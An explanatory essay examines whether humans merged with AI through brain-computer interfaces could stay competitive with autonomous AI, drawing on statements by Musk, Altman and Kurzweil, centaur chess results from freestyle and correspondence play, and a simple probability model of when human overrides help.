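# Whether merged humans would stay competitive against fully autonomous AI

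## The claim that people can keep up with AI by merging with it

Supporters of human-AI merger propose it as a way for people to keep up if machines come to think better than they do. They say that humans who join themselves to such machines, most often through a device in the brain, would share in whatever the machines become able to do. Merger here means a lasting coupling of a human brain with an AI, close enough that the two act as one agent. Autonomous AI means an AI system that carries out a whole task with no human taking part in its decisions. No merged human exists yet, so nobody can test directly whether one could compete with an autonomous AI or whether competition would eliminate the human part.

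The idea has financial backing. Elon Musk launched Neuralink in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which link the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals into it. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described the company's mission as getting ahead of superhuman intelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in favour of merging in 2017 and has since co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. Merger is also one of inventor and author Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecasts.

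### The argument in four steps

The proponents rarely set their reasoning out in order. Put together from their statements, it runs:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans.
2. Whoever falls behind in intelligence loses influence over what happens.
3. A close enough coupling lets a person share in AI's gains.
4. So merger keeps people in control.

Musk has asserted every step. At Neuralink's 2019 presentation, which Verdict reported, he said that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind", but that a fast enough interface would let people "go along for the ride". For the second step, he said in Axios' *Elon Musk* that humans pushed the other primates into small corners of the world after becoming much smarter than them, and that the same could happen to humanity. He asserted the third step in a 2017 remark that *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) quotes.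 With a tight enough symbiosis, he said, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'" but would be you, and would relate to your cortex as your cortex relates to your limbic system, the older part of the brain that handles emotion and drives. He stated the conclusion about control in 2020, when he spoke of a future "controlled by the combined will of the people of Earth", as CleanTechnica reported in *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”* (2020).

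Altman's reasoning differs at the second step. In his essay *The Merge* (2017), he worries more about conflicting aims than about a gap in ability. He writes that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about each other, and that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he sees is that humans serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and then has nothing more to do.) Altman's version requires the two partners to want the same things, but the human partner does not have to be good at the work.

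Kurzweil predicts the largest gain from merging. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports a 2025 lecture in which he predicted that molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. By 2045, he said, people would be "fully merged with AI" and their intelligence would "expand a millionfold". This forecast compares merged people with people today, not with what an AI with no brain attached could do in 2045, so it doesn't show whether merged people would keep up.

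Some advocates of merger don't promise that it would keep humans in control. *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says only that it is hard to see how humans keep their collective grasp on the world without a "fusion of man and machine", among other breakthroughs.

### Where the proponents stand now

Musk has largely given up the fourth step. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, he predicted that companies made up purely of AI and robots would "vastly outperform any corporations that have people in the loop". He compared this to the replacement of human "computers", the clerks who once filled office buildings doing arithmetic by hand. A laptop with a spreadsheet now does more than a whole building of them, and the spreadsheet would be much worse if people worked out some of its cells. Asked about control, he said it would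 be foolish to assume that humans could keep it over a vastly greater intelligence, and he made no exception for people with implants. He hoped instead for AI with the right values, curious enough about the universe to find humanity worth keeping. He still wanted humans "along for the ride", the phrase he had used in 2019, but he no longer relied on the interface to keep them there.

He repeated the forecast in July. According to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he thinks AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten. He asked his interviewer to imagine chimpanzees in charge of people. He had long used Altman's bootloader image as a warning, but by October he was describing it as a possible form of human success, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*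 (2026).

In 2024 Musk still described Neuralink's long-term goal as a closer symbiosis between humans and AI through faster communication, according to *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024). The company's president, DJ Seo, has told a conference in Seoul to expect an implant in an otherwise healthy person within three to four years, a remark that Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* quotes with some alarm.

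Altman has not withdrawn any of his claims, though his wording has softened. "The merge happens slowly," he wrote in a 2025 post that TechRadar covered. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people" and not to replace them, a line that The Nation (2026) contrasted with the 2017 essay. Merge Labs launched publicly in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the start-up's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and lists Altman as a co-founder in a personal capacity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* adds that the work is still at an early research stage. Merge Labs says it plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. In these statements, Altman and the two companies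 promise a more capable user, but not one who will match an AI working alone.

Kurzweil has, if anything, grown more confident. Lifeboat's notice *Ray Kurzweil Predicts AI Will Change Humanity Completely by 2030* (June 2026) reports that he sees his old prediction of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) by 2029 as increasingly conservative. He still expects humanity to merge with the technology eventually.

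A more recent version of the case comes from Bashkansky, who left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals, recorded from outside the skull, into text. In an essay, Bashkansky imagines a 2035 in which the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb", and calls this a human-in-the-loop future in which AI empowers people instead of replacing them. Bashkansky adds a condition that Musk and Altman mostly leave out, which is that the future depends on how far beyond human ability society decides to take its AIs, and that people may choose to pace themselves. If they set such a limit, merged people would not have to keep up with the most capable AI that could be built.

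These forecasts come from people with companies to build, and they state the claim rather than provide evidence for it. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says that Musk's decision to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests".

### How close the coupling is

"Merging" covers very different arrangements. In his essay, Altman counts both plugging electrodes into the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and he thinks the merge began years ago with phones and social media feeds.

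| Coupling | How person and AI work together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | The person makes a request and reads the answer | A search engine or a chatbot |
| Working as a centaur | Person and computer study the same problem as one team, and the person makes the final choice | A chess player who consults a chess program before each move |
| Brain-computer interface | A device carries signals out of the brain, into it, or both | An implant that moves a cursor |
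| Replacing or copying parts of the brain | Hardware or software does work that neurons did before | None yet for reasoning |

Only the lower half of the table can amount to merger as defined above, and today's implants do not reach it. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since 2016, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. Ashlee Vance, in a magazine story also called *The Merge*, describes him as "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". Fine threads lined with electrodes pick up activity in his motor cortex, the region that directs movement, so he can move a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. This is an enormous change for Arbaugh, but the implant does the job of a hand on a mouse. When he plays chess, he still plans his moves without its help.

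Moving down the table lets person and machine exchange more information, faster. It does not automatically improve what the person can contribute until a device starts to change how the brain itself works. That change would also count as enhancement, which means raising a person's own abilities by implant, drug, genetic change or other means, and does not require merging with a machine.

### Three questions that the argument runs together

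Several steps are missing between the claim that coupling with AI lets people share in its gains and the conclusion that merger keeps people in control, and each step depends on a different kind of evidence.

1. Does the human part add anything to the AI's performance?
2. If it does not, will competition remove it?
3. If a merged person does keep up, is that person still in control?

Researchers can measure how a person affects an AI's performance by running the AI on a set of problems with and without the person and comparing the scores. Musk's spreadsheet analogy is about performance in this sense, but it assumes that the person does the same work as the machine, as a clerk would if he calculated one of the cells by hand, more slowly and with more mistakes. A person who stepped in only when the machine was about to go wrong would be doing a different job, and we can't tell from the analogy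 whether anyone could do that job alongside a very strong AI.

The human part of a merged system may survive even if it adds nothing. Competition tends to spread whatever arrangement performs best, whether or not anyone wants it, and this selection pressure works against keeping a part that doesn't help. But a law may require a human signature, customers may insist on a person, or the cost of keeping one may be too small to matter. Whether a human part that adds nothing survives therefore depends more on economics and rules than on neuroscience.

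Whether merged people would stay in control is a further question. A merged person can be sure of matching the AI's results only by accepting everything it proposes, and would then decide nothing. Altman's example of a merge already under way fits poorly with step 4, since he writes that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when". Musk describes the cortex as serving the limbic system to try to show how the slower partner could keep setting the goals, and this raises philosophical problems about identity and control that test scores can't resolve.

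### Augmentation and synergy

Much of the optimism about merger comes from the finding that people do better with AI than without it. This is called augmentation. But "improvement" can also refer to synergy, or complementarity, which means that a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If H is the person's score, A is the AI's and T is the team's, augmentation means T > H and synergy means T > max(H, A).

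Suppose a person alone gets 70 of 100 test questions right, an AI alone gets 90, and the two together get 85. There is augmentation, because the person gained 15 points, but no synergy, because the team did 5 points worse than the AI alone. This can happen if the person corrects 3 of the AI's 10 mistakes but overrules 8 of its correct answers (90 + 3 − 8 = 85).

Someone deciding whether to get an implant will care about the 15-point gain over working unaided, while a rival will care about the 5 points by which the merged person trails the AI alone. A firm that employs the merged person makes 15 errors in every hundred decisions, but a competitor running the same AI by itself makes 10 and has no one to pay. Augmentation measures the merged person against an unmerged one, who has already lost to AI according to the argument's first premise. Whether merged humans can compete depends on synergy,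 which also measures them against the AI alone.

Better AI does not close the gap by itself either. Suppose a new system scores 97 alone and 93 with the person. The person has shared in AI's gains, as step 3 says, and augmentation has grown from 15 points to 23, but the team still trails the AI alone. This argument is also central to the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a halt to AI research, in its reply to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* Its answer is no. A person who could control ten computers at once by thought would be a marvel, but would still lose to an AI that did the same thing ten thousand times faster with a million computers. The site still favours making humans smarter, because smarter people might help find a way out of the danger without having to outpace AI.

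Synergy doesn't quite guarantee that merged people will stay competitive. A human-AI team that scores 92 after an hour may lose the contract to an AI that scores 90 in a second. But without synergy, the merged person has no performance advantage and has to rely on rules, preferences or inertia.

### What AI does alone, and why centaurs are the nearest evidence

Autonomous AI is already in use and improving while the implants are still in trials, so merged humans would have to compete with working products. As of late 2026, coding agents, programs that take an instruction and then write, run and correct software on their own, often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, and in the February interview with Patel, Collison said Waymo and its competitors were already scaling up. When The Economist visited Tesla's Texas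 factory in July, finished cars were driving themselves off the assembly line, and Musk's AI company was building systems to take over programming and other office work. Bashkansky, writing in August, contrasted the hoped-for extension of the self with an automated coworker "that you desperately try to keep up with".

There are no merged humans to test, so the closest evidence comes from centaurs, teams that add a person's judgement to a strong machine and can be compared with the machine alone. How far the results apply to merged humans depends on why centaurs win or lose. If they lose because the person overrules the computer at the wrong moments, a faster link would only deliver the same bad decisions sooner. If they lose because the person reads and types too slowly, or never understands what the computer has found, a good interface might fix the problem, and centaur results would then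 understate what a merged human could do. Those results are the weakest guide to devices that write into the brain or replace parts of it, since such devices could change the person's judgement itself. Bashkansky expects this to happen, with thinking that stays faster even when the AI is switched off. For the judgement people have now, the longest run of results comes from chess, where players have teamed up with computers in organised competition since 1998.

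## Tournament results: human-computer teams in chess

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each man using a computer. Kasparov had lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue the year before and wanted to see what a person and a machine could do as partners. Kasparov (2010) wrote in The New York Review of Books that he had hoped combining "the best of man and machine" would produce better chess than anyone had yet played.

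Both players used Fritz 5, an engine (a program that plays chess), and each had an hour per game. In two of the six games they could also look up positions in a database of about a million past games. The match ended 3–3. Since both sides were centaurs with the same engine, we can't tell from the score whether either centaur would have beaten Fritz playing alone. León hosted more of these contests until 2002, and the Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand won three in a row, but those contests were also between assisted grandmasters.

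### Freestyle chess and the two amateurs

Comparing human-computer teams with engines required tournaments that an engine could enter by itself. Freestyle tournaments admitted people, engines and any mixture of the two, and let players consult whatever they liked. (The shuffled-start variant now also called freestyle is a different game.) Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer held the first one, with very short thinking times, in August 2004. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight larger ones, the PAL/CSS tournaments, which were held on the internet server Playchess and paid out 132,000 euros in prizes.

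Several groups of grandmasters, each working with several computers, entered the first of these tournaments. According to Kasparov's *The chess master and the computer* (2010), the results seemed predictable at first, with teams of human plus machine beating even the strongest computers. *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) reprints his remark that Hydra, a supercomputer built only for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, who played as "ZackS". They ran three computers at once and were very good at getting them to look deeply into the positions that mattered.

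Kasparov famously concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats a strong computer alone, and also beats a strong human with a machine and a worse process. One tournament is weak evidence for this, since a good run of games could have carried an entry past better teams, and the later tournaments give it mixed support. Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, won the third and the sixth, which fits the idea that knowing the software matters more than chess rank. But the second went to Zorchamp, an entry built on Hydra, which Kasparov had described as outclassed. It is unclear how much a person guided Zorchamp's play.

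### What the person did, and how engines took the work over

Engines of that period already beat nearly everyone. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that a $50 program on a home computer would crush most grandmasters. A human partner could therefore help only with tasks other than calculating moves. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big* (November 2013) lists several such tasks as of 2008, when a human with a computer was generally still better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game.

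One way the human player could contribute was by comparing engines. The player ran two or more programs on the same position. If they agreed, he could play the move and save time, and if they disagreed, the position deserved a longer look. This helps most when the engines are about equally strong and make different mistakes. It helps much less when one engine is far stronger than the rest, because overruling it with a weaker engine's move is usually an error. By 2010 one engine was that far ahead. The mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out that the freestyle event in Kasparov's essay took place two years before Rybka took the computer world championship "by storm". In Chow (2010), *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he argued that centaur chess had not taken off because "the amount that the human can contribute keeps shrinking".

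The player could also direct the search. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, and an engine spends part of its time on lines that a good player would dismiss at a glance. By ruling those out, the player let the engine search the others more deeply. He could also play a promising line forward on the screen and have the engine evaluate the resulting position. Faster hardware reduced the need for this help, but better programs reduced it more. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in 1997. Jon Edwards, an American who won the world title in correspondence chess in 2022, used two servers that together, or possibly each, examined about half as many, yet their engines were far stronger than Deep Blue. Programs had become better at choosing which positions to examine and at judging them, the same tasks the human had helped with.

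The human's most valuable job was to notice when the engine had misjudged a position. Edwards describes one of his own games in which engines of the time favoured castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn. He knew this endgame was a draw because the defender could set up a blockade on the dark squares. He moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which he won.

The other example comes from a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards wanted to make a quiet bishop move that seemed to lose a knight, and his engine still evaluated it that way after days of analysis. But four moves later, White could sacrifice a bishop next to the black king and win by force. Edwards (2023) explains in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* that the evaluation changed only after he set up the later position and ran the engine from there.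 He had spotted the idea because he had written a book on that bishop sacrifice.

Engines then got better at this as well. They used to judge positions by rules that programmers had written, but newer ones use neural networks trained on large numbers of positions. Players now have tablebases, which store the correct result of every endgame position with up to seven pieces, so nobody needs to remember which ones are drawn. In 2008 a centaur could predict a program's opening moves and lay a trap, but the opening has since become hard to exploit. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a public database with an evaluation of every opening move, and says that such tools let anyone study all of an opponent's past games. He ran his own old games through neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. He still sees some hope for the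 human, mainly in slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked and plans take dozens of moves.

### How good the centaurs' moves were

Tournament standings depend on pairings and luck as well as quality of play, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, graded the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which he published in 2013, compares 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance is one entrant's games in one event, with at least 100 moves. About half of the engine performances came from international computer championships and the rest from CEGT, a project that rates engines by playing long matches between them. Because the two groups are almost equal in size, each should take about 50 of the top 100 places if centaurs and engines play equally well.

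Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse every position and scored the moves in two ways:

- **Move-matching** is the percentage of moves that were the same as Stockfish's first choice.
- **Average error** is how much worse the moves were than Stockfish's choice, in its own evaluation, averaged over all moves. The unit is the value of a pawn.

He calculated both the raw error and the error scaled to how lopsided the position was, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead. He left out positions where one side led by more than three pawns.

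Centaurs took 8 of the top 10 places in move-matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They did not quite match the engines on either form of average error.

The two results are compatible because move-matching counts every departure from Stockfish's choice equally, while average error depends on how much each departure worsens the position. Suppose a centaur matches 60 moves in 100 and gives up 0.10 pawns on each of the other 40. Its average error is 0.040 pawns per move. An engine that matches only 55 but gives up 0.08 pawns on each of the other 45 has a lower average error, 0.036.

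Average error measures playing strength better than move-matching does, since large mistakes lose games. Move-matching may also overstate how well centaurs play. A player who compares several engines will tend to choose the move that most of them recommend, and the engine used for scoring is likely to recommend it too. But the error comparison may overstate how well the engines play. Regan traces the centaurs' shortfall to the CEGT matches, whose engines had lower errors than those in all the other computer events. The CEGT engines also had more time, with 180 minutes for a 60-move game against 75 to 120 for a freestyle team.

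Regan's first version of the study, in 2010, used Rybka 3 to judge the moves, which risked bias because many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. He later switched to Stockfish 4, which existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung when those teams competed. Stockfish 4 rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had, so it can't settle who was right in a particular position. Regan argues that it can still compare error rates, as a net can show which water holds more particles even if most slip through. His results support the modest claim that from 2005 to 2008, centaurs played at about the level of the best engines with more time, and perhaps a little above engines with the same time.

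### Chess skill did not predict success

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed the same players through conventional tournaments, centaur (human-engine team) tournaments and tournaments between engines. Stronger chess players had no advantage in centaur tournaments. The ability to succeed with an engine was unrelated to ordinary chess skill, and in some comparisons the relation was negative. This suggests that people don't contribute ordinary chess judgement to the team, since stronger players would then make stronger centaurs.

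Krakowski and colleagues found that neither the humans nor the AI in isolation accounted for the differences in performance, even in the engine tournaments, where the machine plays the moves. The differences came from how people and engines worked together. People still have to choose the hardware, set up the program and prepare its openings, so an "engine alone" has usually had a good deal of human help before the game begins.

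This is better evidence for Kasparov's view of process than ZackS's victory, because it covers many players in several kinds of event. But it doesn't show that centaurs beat engines, because some people could be reliably better than others at working with an engine even if none of them made it stronger.

Expertise in a field may not carry over when humans merge with AI. An implant would give a surgeon or a trader the machine's abilities, but the human share of the work might then require a talent they lack. Their old expertise could even get in the way. Edwards warns correspondence chess players about this when he tells them to give up favourite openings that the engine rates as inferior.

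### Engines pull ahead

In 2014 the chess enthusiasts Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson organised two matches to test whether a grandmaster with a weaker engine could match a stronger one, as Daniel Naroditsky explains in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*. Naroditsky played the first match, in July, with help from Rybka 3, a 2008 engine. He lost to Stockfish 5 by 3½ to ½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

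Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-best player in the world, lost 3–1 to Stockfish in August. He had computer help in only two of the four games, though the match is sometimes cited as a loss by a centaur. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* (2014) reports that he played the other two without help, with the white pieces and an extra pawn. Stockfish won each pair of games 1½–½. The game record *Nakamura / Rybka* confirms that the assisted games were a draw in 56 moves and a loss in 46.

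The equipment was unequal by design. Nakamura's Rybka had a rating about 200 points below Stockfish's and ran on a 2008 MacBook, while Stockfish ran on an eight-core Mac Pro, as *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* describes. Chess ratings translate into expected scores. A player rated *d* points below the opponent should score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

per game, which comes to 0.24 for a gap of 200. Rybka alone should therefore have scored about half a point in two games, and Nakamura and Rybka together scored exactly half a point. If the same gap applied to Naroditsky's match, Rybka alone should have scored about one point in four games, and the pair scored half of one.

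The slow laptop probably made the real gap larger than 200 points, so Nakamura may have added something. Six games are far too few to measure how much, but they suggest that a world-class player could not close a gap of this size, roughly the gain from a few years of engine development. A merged person whose AI is one generation old might be in the same position. These matches don't show whether Nakamura could have improved Stockfish itself, because he never had its help.

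The freestyle tournaments provide more direct evidence. The website Infinity Chess continued them after the PAL/CSS series ended, and its 2017 Ultimate Challenge, with $20,000 in prize money, was won by an engine called Zor. One event proves little, as with ZackS, and Zor must also have had an operator. But the best centaur came third, even though centaurs could use the same kinds of engine and add their own judgement.

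### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess offers the most favourable conditions for a human partner, where players have days for each move and a game can last for years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so in practice every top player competes as part of a human-computer team. ICCF's Rules Committee has discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win a majority, according to the federation's *Report of the Rules Director*.

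Before engines were strong, the best players won often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Such margins have since almost disappeared, as the cross-tables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* and the reports on other finals show. In the cross-tables, a win counts one point and a draw half a point.

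| Final | Began | Winner | Score in 16 games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | Marjan Šemrl | 11 | 6 |
| 28th | 2013 | Leonardo Ljubičić | 10 | 4 |
| 29th | 2015 | Aleksandr Dronov | 9½ | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020 | Jon Edwards | 9 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022 | Ten players shared the title | 8½ | 1 |

The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 percent of the games in the 28th final were draws. The winner, Croatian engineer Leonardo Ljubičić, said that success depends on having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent". Fischer (2016) reports in *A 30 month tournament* that Ljubičić spent two to three hours a day on his games and twice as much at weekends, and argues that for once the human factor improves the results instead of causing errors.

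Readers who commented on Fischer's article were not convinced. One pointed out that all four of Ljubičić's wins came against the bottom four players in the table, and that 94 percent of the games among the top fourteen were draws. Ljubičić answered that when nearly every game is a draw, anyone who loses once will land near the bottom. Another reader offered better evidence of a human contribution. He said he had climbed from a rating of 1800 to above 2500 on an eight-year-old computer, mostly by tailoring his openings to each opponent's habits. If that is right, hardware alone did not decide games in 2016, at least below the very top.

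Six years later Edwards won the title with two wins and fourteen draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from a blunder so trivial that the opponent must have entered the wrong move, and Edwards confirms this was a clerical error. The other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards finished level with three rivals on nine points and ahead of them by a quarter of a point on tie-break, so he would not have been champion without the clerical error.

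Without the forfeiting player's games, 120 remain. Edwards's published cross-table shows four decisive results among them, including the clerical error, and The Spectator counts only one as an ordinary win.

The game Edwards put the most effort into, against Sergey Osipov, was a draw. He says he spent thousands of hours on it. He aimed for a locked position and a plan of several stages, in which he would force a black pawn forward step by step and then break through on the other side of the board. At each turn, the engine gave more than a dozen of his possible moves the same evaluation, so its evaluations didn't show which ones served the plan. He still ran it for at least five days on every move. It took him 37 moves to force the pawn to the square he wanted. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He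 tried another way, and the game was drawn on move 119.

Edwards, not the engine, supplied the plan in this game, and he sees the game as proof that a person can plan beyond the engine's horizon. But the engine had rated the position as roughly level, and the game was drawn.

*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the results of the next final, the 33rd championship, which ended in August 2025 after almost three years. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws. The other ten were all wins against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who had died during the event. The sixteen surviving players drew all 120 of their games against one another, so the ten with wins against Dronov shared the title.

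The 34th final began in December 2024 with fifteen players because the ICCF couldn't find seventeen who were qualified and willing to play. By August 2026, players had finished 54 percent of the games, "unfortunately all in draws," as Tani (2026) wrote in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

### Why draws hide the human contribution

These tables don't rule out that the human still adds something, because a drawn game gives very little evidence of who played better.

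Chess experts have long believed that the game is a draw if both sides play well, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player loses only by making a mistake big enough to turn a drawn position into a lost one. In correspondence chess, where a modern engine has days to calculate, it hardly ever makes such a mistake. A human who slightly improved the engine's moves would therefore get the same result as one who merely copied them.

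The 120 draws put an upper limit on how often anyone is likely to turn an advantage into a win. When an event doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 2.5 percent. So even if human skill still makes a difference at this level, it probably decides at most a few games in a hundred.

Every player in these finals is a centaur, so the results also don't show how centaurs would fare against an engine alone. Edwards dismisses people who say they could draw against correspondence grandmasters by running Stockfish on a laptop. "Were it so simple, let them prove it", he writes. He notes that Russian players, whom sanctions had cut off from powerful computers, finished near the bottom of a recent team Olympiad, which suggests that equipment still mattered. Yet three of the ten champions of the 33rd final are Russian.

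To reduce draws, the Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from unbalanced openings, in which one side is already in some trouble, so that a slightly better player has a chance to win from the better side or save the game from the worse one. The ICCF has begun trying this with players rated around 2500. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion started by Uski (2025), one participant was pleased to be in a tournament where "99% of the games will not be draws". Such a tournament would be a real test of what the human adds if it also admitted unassisted engines.

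Correspondence chess is the most relevant form of chess to the question of merger because players have days for every move and can study the engine's output for as long as they like. A faster link to the computer can only help centaurs if slow communication is what limits them. If people still had much to add that only a slow link was holding back, it should show up in these games first. Ceiling effects could be hiding some of the human contribution, but wins declined even though players had all the time they needed, which suggests that speed of communication was never the main problem. Against Lobanov, Edwards contributed knowledge of a particular sacrifice, which he could convey to the computer with a few clicks.

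### Chess as a model for work

Centaurs became famous beyond chess because they seemed to offer reassurance about automation. In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model of future work, in which people who work well with intelligent machines do well. On this view, it matters little that a computer is better than a person, as long as the two together are better than the computer alone.

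Cowen began to doubt the example in the same year. In a blog post that Business Insider covered in November 2013, he considered the evidence that engines were catching up with centaurs and asked, "what are humans still good for?" Kasparov was still confident in 2017, the year Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best machines. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) repeated the lesson of the 2005 tournament in the Harvard Business Review as a reason to think that smart machines would probably not replace human workers, although the result was sixteen years old and engines had changed greatly since then.

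The pseudonymous essayist Gwern considers this kind of reassurance "very irresponsible". In a Reddit comment that avturchin (2018) reposted as *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern argues that engines were obviously going to keep improving and the human would then become a liability. Gwern estimates that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade" and would have been shorter if companies had continued serious research on computer chess after Deep Blue, or if centaur tournaments had been held more regularly.

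The estimate is reasonable, though it depends on the start and end dates used. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 came eleven years before the last PAL/CSS tournament in 2008 and twenty years before Zor's win in 2017. Correspondence players still occasionally won games through their own ideas until about 2020, but those wins came against other centaurs.

Programs first beat top professionals much later in Go than in chess, and Gwern estimates that centaurs could have outplayed the best Go programs for a year at most. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 after badly misjudging a position, and a strong human partner might have caught errors like that one. When an improved version, Master, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in 2017, people were so far behind that Gwern thinks they could only have made the program's play worse. The still stronger AlphaGo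 Zero followed within months. Gwern's view is an inference from the size of the program's lead. It can't be checked against results because Go never had a series of centaur tournaments like those in chess.

The shorter period in Go weakens the case for merger if it reflects a general pattern. Chess engines took decades to get from amateur level to well past the world champion, and for a long part of that time people and engines had different strengths. Go programs made the same progress in a few years. An AI that improves quickly may pass through the stage where a human partner is useful before anyone has built, tested and approved an implant.

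A commenter on the repost, norswap, objected that one can't generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information to "the whole range of human endeavours". Gwern replied some years later that, if so, Cowen and Kasparov should not have written books making that generalisation when they liked its conclusion.

The reply is fair to Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection. If chess was a poor guide to work when centaurs were winning, it didn't become a better one when they stopped. Edwards, who has more experience as a centaur than almost anyone, does generalise from chess to other work. He calls correspondence chess "the canary in the coal mine" and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to face the same pressure within a decade.

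Whether he is right depends on how closely another field resembles chess in the ways that made the human partner dispensable. A chess engine is given the whole position, so the player has no information about the game that the engine lacks. Every game also ends in a clear result, so programmers can find and fix an engine's weaknesses by having it play millions of games. A doctor may know something about a patient that isn't in the file, and may wait years to learn whether a treatment was the right one. Programming is closer to chess, because a computer can run the code and test it within seconds.

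## Theory: when adding a person improves on AI alone

Draws make small improvements hard to detect in chess, but many decisions in medicine and business turn out to be either right or wrong. For these decisions, simple arithmetic shows when giving a person the final say improves accuracy and when the AI would do better alone.

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a torn ligament. The AI gives the right answer with probability *a*, and the person, working alone, with probability *h*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by the AI makes it neither more nor less likely that the person is mistaken too. There are four possible outcomes:

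| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | *ah* | *h*(1 − *a*) |
| **Person wrong** | *a*(1 − *h*) | (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) |

If the two agree, there is nothing to settle. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because the question has only two answers. Suppose the person overrules the AI in a share *r* of the cases where only the person is right, and in a share *s* of the cases where only the AI is right. Overruling the AI when it is wrong turns a mistake into a correct answer, and overruling it when it is right does the opposite. The team's gain over the AI alone is therefore

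gain = *r* · *h*(1 − *a*) − *s* · *a*(1 − *h*)

A person who never overrules the AI (*r* = *s* = 0) leaves the score unchanged. A person who always overrules it (*r* = *s* = 1) changes the score by *h* − *a*, which lowers the team to the person's own level if the AI is stronger.

### How the requirement grows as AI improves

Suppose the person is right 80 percent of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | *r* must exceed |
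|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8% of cases | 18% of cases | 2.25 × *s* |
| 0.99 | 0.8% of cases | 19.8% of cases | 24.75 × *s* |

A perfect referee could add 8 points with the weaker AI but only 0.8 points with the stronger one, and the person has to be far more selective to add anything to the stronger one. The last column shows the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. An AI that is right 99 times for every mistake has odds of 99 and the person has odds of 4, so the ratio is 99/4, or 24.75.

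If the person has some skill as a referee, with *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2, they overrule the AI three times as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. Adding this person raises accuracy by 1.2 points with the 90 percent AI but lowers it by 3.5 points with the 99 percent AI. To break even with the 99 percent AI while keeping every correct overruling, the person would have to cut *s* from 0.2 to 0.024.

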